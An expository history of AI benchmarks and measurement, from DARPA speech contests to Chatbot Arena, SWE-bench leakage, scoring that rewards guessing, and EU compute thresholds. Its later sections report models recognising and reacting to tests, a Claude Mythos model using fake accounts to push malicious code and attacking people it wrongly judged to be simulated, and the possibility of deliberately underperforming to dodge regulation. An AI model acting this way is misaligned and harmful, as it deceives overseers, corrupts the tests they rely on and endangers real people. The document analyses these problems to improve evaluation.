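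When a measure is replaced, running the old and new ones side by side for a while lets people convert between them, but the overlap can also invite manipulation. The EU planned to set its later CO₂ targets as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's results on the new emissions test for cars, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that manufacturers were declaring higher emissions on the new test than they had measured. The EU then based the starting point on the measured values.

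## How shared test sets organised AI research, 1980s to 2024

AI researchers had hardly any tests before the 1980s, when their main American funder introduced some. Other tests have since replaced those, but developers still report progress much as researchers did then, by a score on a shared set of problems.

### Funding people instead of projects

From the early 1960s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for much of American AI research. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its first computing programmes, believed in funding people and leaving them alone. Grants of two or three million dollars a year went to a few leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives and 45 interviews. One grantee they quote, Edward Feigenbaum, recalled that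 the students of a few famous figures were "in".

Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to one account quoted by Koch and Peterson, they went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks. This looks much like the patronage Allen described in the British navy, and the reason was similar, since the funder could not tell a sound project with bad luck from a poor one. But unlike junior naval officers, who watched their captains, the grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another.

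Speech and translation research lost most of its funding before the rest of AI did. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, the linguist Mark Liberman blames John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. He complained that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment." Funding for the rest of AI also collapsed in the 1980s, after companies oversold programs that relied on thousands of hand-written rules.

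Any new speech programme therefore had to convince sceptics. The abstract of a talk to the AAAS (2011), an American scientific society, describes the arrangement DARPA adopted as an attempt to insure against fraud. Jelinek's group at IBM had already been comparing its own programs by scoring them automatically on fixed recordings. DARPA managers Allen Sears and then Charles Wayne made this a contest between laboratories.

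### The common task

A round of the contest worked roughly like this:

1. DARPA defined the task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud.
2. Every team received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its program.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed NIST in 1988, held back other recordings that no team had heard.
4. The teams ran their programs on the hidden recordings, and the Bureau scored all the results with one formula.
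5. When the results came out, each team had to explain its method to DARPA and to its rivals.

The formula was the *word error rate*, which adds up the words a program got wrong, left out or inserted, and divides by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "show me all the ships in the gulf" and the program writes "show me tall ships in the golf", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The measure is crude because it counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the".

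Shared testing settled an argument about speech recognition. In 1987 a program from Carnegie Mellon that used hand-written rules competed with one from the company BBN that used statistics to work out which words most probably produced the sounds. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. It won clearly the next year, when five more teams joined.

Researchers grumbled that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. Liberman thinks it had unplanned advantages. A small laboratory could enter the field without collecting its own recordings, and DARPA could point to steady small gains when asking for more money, even while no program was good enough to sell. By 2010, he wrote, those gains had made speech recognition and translation usable without any major breakthrough. The statistician David Donoho later gave the arrangement much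 of the credit for the success of machine learning, in which programs improve by adjusting to examples.

The contests also meant that funders no longer had to rely on a laboratory's own claims. Teams could not choose an easy test or memorise the answers, which they had never seen. The Bureau, like the private meters in the London coal trade, had no stake in the outcome. An unknown laboratory with a low error rate could therefore beat a famous one, and a manager at DARPA did not have to judge researchers by their manner.

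### Translation scores and ImageNet

Translation was harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 researchers at IBM published a formula called BLEU. It calculates what fraction of the single words in a program's output also appear in a human translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then combines the four fractions and penalises output that is too short.

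BLEU scores a machine translation by comparing its wording with a human translation. If the human wrote "the ship left the harbour at noon", the machine translation "the ship left the harbour at night" shares 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs of consecutive words, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.81 out of 1. "The vessel departed from port at midday" is a correct translation but scores zero, because it shares no pair of consecutive words with the human version. Such errors partly average out over a long document, and BLEU was so much cheaper than hiring readers that researchers could use it every day.

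Image researchers had no such trouble, since a photograph of a dog has an obvious label. ImageNet's makers paid online workers to label its roughly 1.3 million photographs. In the 2012 contest, programs had five guesses at the label of each hidden photograph. AlexNet, a *neural network* (a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers), failed to guess the label of about 15% of the photographs, against 26% for the runner-up. Its design was close to one from 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, which became practical once its makers could train it on graphics chips.

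Each of these tests, and some that followed them, eventually gave way to another.

| Test | Who scored it | What has replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech contests, from 1987 | National Bureau of Standards | Telephone calls, then mixed collections of public recordings |
| MNIST, handwritten digits, 1990s | Researchers themselves | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), because the digits became too easy, and then larger sets of photographs |
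| BLEU, from 2002 | A program that anyone could run | Human judges, and programs trained to imitate them |
| ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2017 | The organisers | Tests that combine many tasks, mostly in language |
| MMLU, 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from 2020 | Mostly the developers | Harder questions, and long tasks that a system must carry out |

Translation contests have kept more of the original arrangement than most. Yvette Graham explains in a text for the OECD that their organisers collect new documents from the web that no team has seen, and that many people judge the translations without knowing which system produced them.

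### Why the neutral scorer disappeared

The history of MNIST shows how the field stopped relying on government agencies to run shared tests. Researchers at Bell Laboratories made it by improving a set of handwritten digits from NIST, then released it, answers included, for anyone to use. Conferences began to run contests without NIST or DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them. Downloading a test was free and took minutes, so most researchers had little reason to wait for an official round. By 2022 the US government was spending more than $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion between them. Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters," although NIST has since taken on new work in AI.

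The ImageNet organisers had also limited how often a team could test its system. In 2015 they barred a team from Baidu for a year because it had used extra accounts to exceed the limit. After the contest ended in 2017, researchers scored their own systems on 50,000 photographs whose labels were public, and nobody could count their attempts.

Repeated attempts matter because the more versions a team tries, the more its best score is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will probably score about 83%, and the team can publish that figure honestly. On 50,000 photographs, the best of the 100 would gain less than half a point by chance.

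Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that public tests mostly stayed reliable, although statisticians had expected repeated use to make them less so. Programs that did better on ImageNet also did better on other sets of images. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection designed to resemble ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main programs of the period on it. The programs ranked in the same order, though their accuracy generally does not carry over from one collection to another.

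Hardt concludes that a benchmark's useful product is a ranking. In that respect, it is much like the Rockwell hardness test for steel. He doubts that even the rankings are as stable now, because a language model's training data may include test answers from the web. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) goes further, describing the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight as tools of market positioning.

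### How few tests, and from how few places

Reliance on a handful of tests was measurable well before then. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) analysed Papers With Code, a public catalogue that recorded which papers used which datasets, and calculated a *Gini coefficient* for each of 133 research topics, such as face recognition. Economists use this figure to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. If 100 papers each use one of five datasets, split 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5, the coefficient is 0.60.

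That was the median for a topic in 2020. After allowing for each topic's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language research, where researchers more often made datasets for their own topic. In more than half the computer vision topics, researchers took at least 71.9% of their datasets from other topics, and only 7.49% of image-generation papers used a dataset made for that purpose.

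Twelve institutions, most of them Western, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The makers of two of the eight have since withdrawn them, one because of serious ethical violations.

Volunteers and automatic searches filled the catalogue, which covers recent papers better than old ones. Koch and colleagues found that most of the papers it missed had few citations, so the overall picture is probably right. It is less clear whether the concentration is bad. A community has to use a test before it can find out whether the test is any good, and most laboratories cannot obtain some datasets, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars.

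Metrologists want everyone to use the same kilogram, which suits flour and iron equally well. But a test set of photographs from a few Western laboratories favours programs that recognise what is in those photographs, and a researcher who pursues a high score on it adopts its makers' view of what matters.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson think that shared test sets narrowed AI research, and that the narrowing also sped up progress. They counted the papers on each of five approaches to AI among about 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks increased sharply from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed level and so became a smaller share of the growing field.

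Their explanation starts with careers. If a paper needs a record score to get into a good conference, the safest plan is to improve the current record-holder slightly. After 2012 the surest improvement was a larger network trained on more data, which suited companies with plenty of computing power and data. Researchers gave less weight to other merits, such as learning from little data. Many earlier papers had plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, feared that the research literature was turning into a "giant leaderboard" in which insight no longer counted.

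Koch and Peterson also give the case for benchmarks. Before benchmarks, rival schools had argued for thirty years without settling much. Afterwards, researchers could see at once which idea worked, without waiting for peer review or an agreed theory, and the field advanced faster than it ever had. They think it is impossible to say whether this is better than slower, more varied science.

The history of benchmarks suggests that they were not enough to narrow the field. Between the late 1980s and 2012, researchers competed on shared tests and still pursued several approaches, which had similar scores and were popular at different times. The field narrowed when one approach could use far more data and computing power than the others. Benchmarks also helped two unfashionable approaches gain ground, since neural networks were as out of favour before 2012 as statistical speech recognition had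 been before 1987. Counts of papers can't show whether the neglected approaches would have got further with more support.

### A benchmark as a measuring instrument

Both sides of that argument assume that a higher score means a better program. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, checked this assumption for one test as an engineer would check a micrometer. They asked how much its readings vary (its *precision*) and how small a difference it can detect (its *resolution*).

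The WS353 test consists of 353 pairs of English words. At least 13 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. A program rates the same pairs, and its score is the *rank correlation* between its ratings and the people's average ratings. The score is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. More than 1,500 papers had cited WS353 by 2019. Researchers now test language models on whole passages and questions instead.

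The raters disagreed widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) averaging 1.7 points per pair. For "precedent" and "antecedent", some people gave 0 and others 9.5. Averaging 13 ratings cuts the random part of this variation to about half a point, so the average is steadier than the individual ratings suggest.

But averaging does not remove an error that all the observers share, as Youden found with physical constants. When Welty and colleagues collected new ratings from 50 people, the average for "Arafat" and "peace" dropped from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because people no longer had the peace talks of the 1990s in mind.

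To find the smallest difference in word similarity that the WS353 test could reliably measure, researchers showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which pair's words were more alike. The WS353 ratings for "computer" and "keyboard" and for "planet" and "sun" differ by only 0.4 points, and 80% of people called the two pairs equally similar. People's answers matched the WS353 ratings 95% of the time only when the ratings were at least 1.8 points apart. Nearly half of all possible comparisons in the test involve smaller differences.

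Welty and colleagues then took four programs whose published scores seemed to show steady improvement, and compared each one with the 13 raters individually.

| Program | Published score (against the average rating) | Mean score against single raters | Standard deviation across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 | 0.108 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 | 0.114 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 | 0.127 |
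| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 | 0.125 |

The differences between programs are much smaller than the differences between raters. A statistical test of each pair of programs gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four programs.

This is probably too harsh. The published figures match a test that treats each program's raters as a separate group, although the same 13 people rated all four programs. Comparing the programs rater by rater would remove much of the variation between raters, as the cross-over design did with rabbits, and might well have shown a difference. The programs also ranked in the same order in two new sets of ratings.

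But the programs' scores changed a great deal. ESA, the weakest program, scored higher on the original ratings than the strongest did on one of the new sets. Anyone comparing those two scores would have picked the wrong program, much as a merchant would go wrong by comparing heaped bushels with level ones.

Welty and colleagues wanted benchmark makers to publish how they had collected their data and how far the results could be trusted, as a calibration certificate does for a weight. Few did, judging by Perrier's later complaint about the field.

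## AI measures that misled and stayed in use, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, buyers, journalists and governments began to follow scores that had mostly interested researchers. Developers quoted the scores when launching models, and companies used them to decide which model to buy. A good score was now worth a lot of money, and some models had begun to recognise when they were being tested.

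### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks language models (the programs behind chatbots) by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into points, using a formula that sports bodies also use to rate players. A gap in points predicts how often one model will beat another:

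share of contests A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one that leads by 17 points about 52%.

The formula assumes that every score comes from an unbiased sample of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, Google tested ten, and university laboratories tested none.

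On any benchmark, luck inflates the best of several scores, even when all the versions tested are identical. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They entered one Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena, as the operator is now called, replied that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from the noise. The benefit shrinks as the number of votes grows. After 1,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. After 3,000 votes, the excess would be about 13 points.

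Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how widely they had chosen to vary the simulated versions. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors voted. Arena's estimate of how much luck adds to a score seems closer to the truth.

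Private testing also shows a company what visitors like. When Cohere entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, their scores were 38 points apart. Arena considers it good for its site to help developers find their best model, which is true if they release the version they tested. The Llama 4 model that Meta first entered in the public ranking was tuned for conversation and was not the one people could download.

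Companies can also train on the visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received less than 30%. The researchers then trained a model on different mixes of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a set of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that the question set had only 500 fixed items and that an AI model judged the answers. The experiment still suggests that a developer can improve its Arena score without making its model much better overall, as carmakers did with the official fuel test.

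Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its score would be marked provisional until 2,000 new people had voted. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions, and a score stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Fresh votes remove the luck from a score, but a company still benefits from having practised on the site's visitors.

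The criticism did not hurt Arena's business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and that every major laboratory used the leaderboard. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, although it sells its service to the developers whose models it ranks.

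### Coding problems with leaked answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. It draws on bug reports from 12 public Python projects and the fixes programmers made. The model gets a bug report and the faulty code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each problem. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers soon quoted the score at almost every launch. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other companies to do the same.

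OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems.

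In about a third of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing a correct repair. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests also checked for things the problem had not mentioned. In one case, the programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the hidden tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.

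If nobody could pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure improvement. But a model that had seen the answers during training could score above 83.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model referred in its written reasoning to the release notes for a later version of the software, which named an option that the hidden tests required.

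OpenAI then had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem, looking for signs that they remembered it. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given little more than the identifying number.

A test of problem-solving works only if the person or program taking it has not seen the solutions. SWE-bench consisted of public problems whose solutions were also public, on websites that developers routinely use for training. Physical standards do not have this weakness, since a reference weight is just as useful after a laboratory publishes its mass to nine decimal places.

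In February OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that by July the company had audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models are scored on these tests, but it published examples that anyone could check, and its findings counted against a test it had made and another it had recommended.

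Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would give the results of any audit, the requirements the hidden tests assume, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the problems that passed checking. Medical laboratories already do something similar when their HbA1c certificates list the reagent batches used. With an audit trail, readers in 2025 would have known that a score of 80% was close to the limit. Finding that out took at least six engineers per problem, so somebody would have to pay for the work.

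### Scoring that rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which people call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring is partly to blame. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Developers train their models to do well on these tests, and a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that admits uncertainty.

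Suppose two models take a 100-question test and know the answers to the same 60 questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank. The second guesses on them and is right a quarter of the time, which adds ten correct answers and thirty wrong ones.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| One-third | 60 | 60 |
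| One | 40 | 60 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the model that made thirty false statements ranks higher. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is more than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 25% for a penalty of one-third of a point, which is why examiners have sometimes used that penalty on four-choice tests. It is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for nine points.

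A benchmark's makers therefore have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, and no single penalty suits both a pub quiz and a question about drug doses. Accuracy scoring sets the penalty at zero, which is also a choice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. This may matter less for SWE-bench, one of the eight, because a repair either works or it doesn't. Even so, a programmer would usually rather hear that a model couldn't fix a bug than receive a repair that only looks right.

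Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want the owners of those benchmarks to change the scoring. Under the current scoring, a developer that taught its model to abstain more often would drop in the rankings, and a customer comparing two scores would not know why. A doctor's laboratory that changed its HbA1c scale alone would have had a similar problem. Rescoring would take fairly little work, since testers could run the same questions and apply both scoring rules for a while. But the new scores would not be comparable with the published ones, and no single body owns the benchmarks or can tell their users to switch.

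### Tests named after something else

A benchmark can have sound questions and a sensible scoring rule and still not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced or used them. About half of the articles claimed to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. More than a quarter reused convenient material, such as existing exams, without checking that it represented the quality in question.

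Exam questions written for people can mislead when they are used to test AI. The writers of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well on the exam may do badly on the same kind of problem with awkward numbers. Someone who reads the score as a measure of "mathematical reasoning" will expect too much of the model. A school can use the exam safely because pupils' skills tend to go together, so a pupil who solves hard problems can usually also multiply. Nobody has shown that a language model's skills go together in the same way.

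Arena's votes record which answer a visitor preferred, and people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. If a visitor asks a medical question and cannot tell which of two answers is right, the vote measures style. Developers who train on the votes will then improve the style, just as Barzel's apple growers had reason to make their fruit redder.

The review offers benchmark makers a checklist of better practices. Psychologists have long used two statistical checks of whether a test measures what its name claims. Different tests of the same quality should rank people similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different qualities should rank them less similarly (*discriminant validity*). If two "honesty" benchmarks ranked models very differently, at least one would be misnamed. If an honesty benchmark ranked them exactly as a general knowledge test did, it would probably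 be measuring knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

A valid test of a model may still provide little evidence of its effects on people. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), several of them from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, point out in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks score separate answers to separate questions. A hospital wants to know what happens when tired staff use a system for months, and whether they notice its mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests with the people who will use the system. These tests are slower and cost more. They add context that benchmarks lack, but each result applies mainly to the place where researchers ran the test, so they can't replace a benchmark's ranking of all models on a common scale.

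### Models that recognise a test

Developers and governments also test how models behave, such as whether a model will lie or break into a computer to finish a task. The testers usually invent the situation. If the model detects this, it may behave differently, and the test will then not show how it behaves in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

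A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic tried to count the cases where it made a difference. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state studied each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge then scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. The share of transcripts with a high score was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

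A little algebra shows why that matters. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *t* its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects one, and *r* its rate when it does not. Then:

measured rate = s × t + (1 − s) × r

A model might misbehave in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. A second model that misbehaves 1.4% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score. If neither model suspects a test when customers use it, the first will misbehave about seven times as often. Running the test a thousand more times would only make the 1.4% figure more precise.

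Test awareness also distorts comparisons between old and new models. If an earlier version of the first model had suspected a test in only half the runs, its measured rate would have been 5.5%. The drop from 5.5% to 1.4% would look like progress, even though the newer version behaved no better either when it suspected a test or when it did not. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later trials, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

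A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, if the model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence, which seems right because in July the model was wrong about who was real.

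Evaluators often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. That evidence may become scarcer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that some of the properties overseers rely on were weakening faster than expected.

Physical standards did not have this difficulty, because a weight on a balance cannot respond to the inspector. A dishonest grocer might behave well during an inspection, but the inspector tested the weight. Volkswagen's cars did respond to emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because it has learned from a vast amount of text that includes descriptions of AI tests. It can detect clues such as a supposed company with only three employees or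 a password left conveniently in an open file.

Inspectors traditionally deal with such behaviour by arriving unannounced, and an evaluator can try to do the same by making the test look more like real work. The most realistic tests involve real systems and real people, and the July incident shows what can happen then. Another approach is to train a model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. But checking whether the training has worked requires observing the model when it does not suspect a test.

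### Training compute in European law

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers settled in December 2023, puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. To identify those models, it uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

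Compute was attractive because there was no accepted test of capability, and models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. A developer has to plan and pay for the computers in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. The Act can therefore require it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. The Act treats it in roughly that way, since a developer can argue that its model is safe despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

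The compute threshold has become less selective. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, which probably made it the first model above the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than thirty such models, many of which were no longer among the best.

Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The operations needed to train a language model come to roughly six times its number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) times the number of pieces of text it reads. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces for its V3 model of December 2024:

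6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Epoch estimated in 2024 that methods were improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 using a twenty-seventh as many. Models can also gain ability after training by spending longer on each answer, and the threshold does not count that computing. Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) warned that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast.

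Lawmakers expected some of this. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission can do so without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The right new threshold is less obvious. A higher one would drop the outdated models but miss more of the efficient ones, and a lower one would do the opposite. Replacing compute with a capability test would address both problems but bring in the other faults. Compute is a poor measure of capability, but the available capability tests are probably easier to influence. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could let its model do badly on a benchmark, while hiding the use of thousands of processors for several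 months is much harder. Developers can still stay just below a compute threshold or train a small model on a larger one's answers. To limit the second practice, the Act's preamble says that computing used to generate training text counts towards the total.

### Which measures people can drop

SWE-bench Verified was the easiest to abandon. OpenAI could stop reporting it without anyone's permission, and hardly any contracts or laws depended on it. Old scores also lose their value quickly, since few people care how a two-year-old model compares with a new one. A developer that changes coding tests only has to run the new one on a few current models, whereas an archaeologist who gave up the old radiocarbon half-life would have had to reinterpret decades of dates.

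An American compute threshold also disappeared quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because the government had changed, not because the measure had been found faulty. California later used the same threshold in its frontier AI law.

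Accuracy scoring is harder to remove because so many separate benchmarks use it, and a developer that changes alone looks worse. Arena keeps its position because a rival would have to attract a similar crowd of visitors before its votes meant much. Both resemble LIBOR in that each user relies on the measure largely because everyone else does, though much less money is at stake. Developers and governments still use tests of behaviour, although evaluation awareness casts doubt on the results, because they have nothing better to use before a release.

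Because AI benchmarks are easy to replace, people have less time to learn what the scores mean in practice. Doctors could trust HbA1c because laboratories kept one scale long enough to learn what a result of 7% meant for patients. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months, and its recommended successor ran into problems within five months. That was too little time for anyone to learn much about what a score of 80% meant for the companies that bought the model.

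## Public bodies and shared methods for measuring AI, 2023 to 2026

No public body looked after SWE-bench Verified. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that might look after such measures, and the national laboratories that maintain the standards for physical units in Britain and the United States have joined them.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. The institutes' researchers test advanced models, sometimes before release. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

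| Original name | Later names |
|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute (AISI), February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by October 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2023 | NIST AI Consortium, May 2026 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 |

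The network confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part, since the American government had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. Ten governments can presumably agree more easily on how to test a model than on which models are too dangerous.

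The latest American names follow Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NIST explains on its *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* page that it is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, as the order directs. The centre's full new name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST documents from before October therefore use "AI" and many later ones use "SI", but both terms seem to mean the same kind of system.

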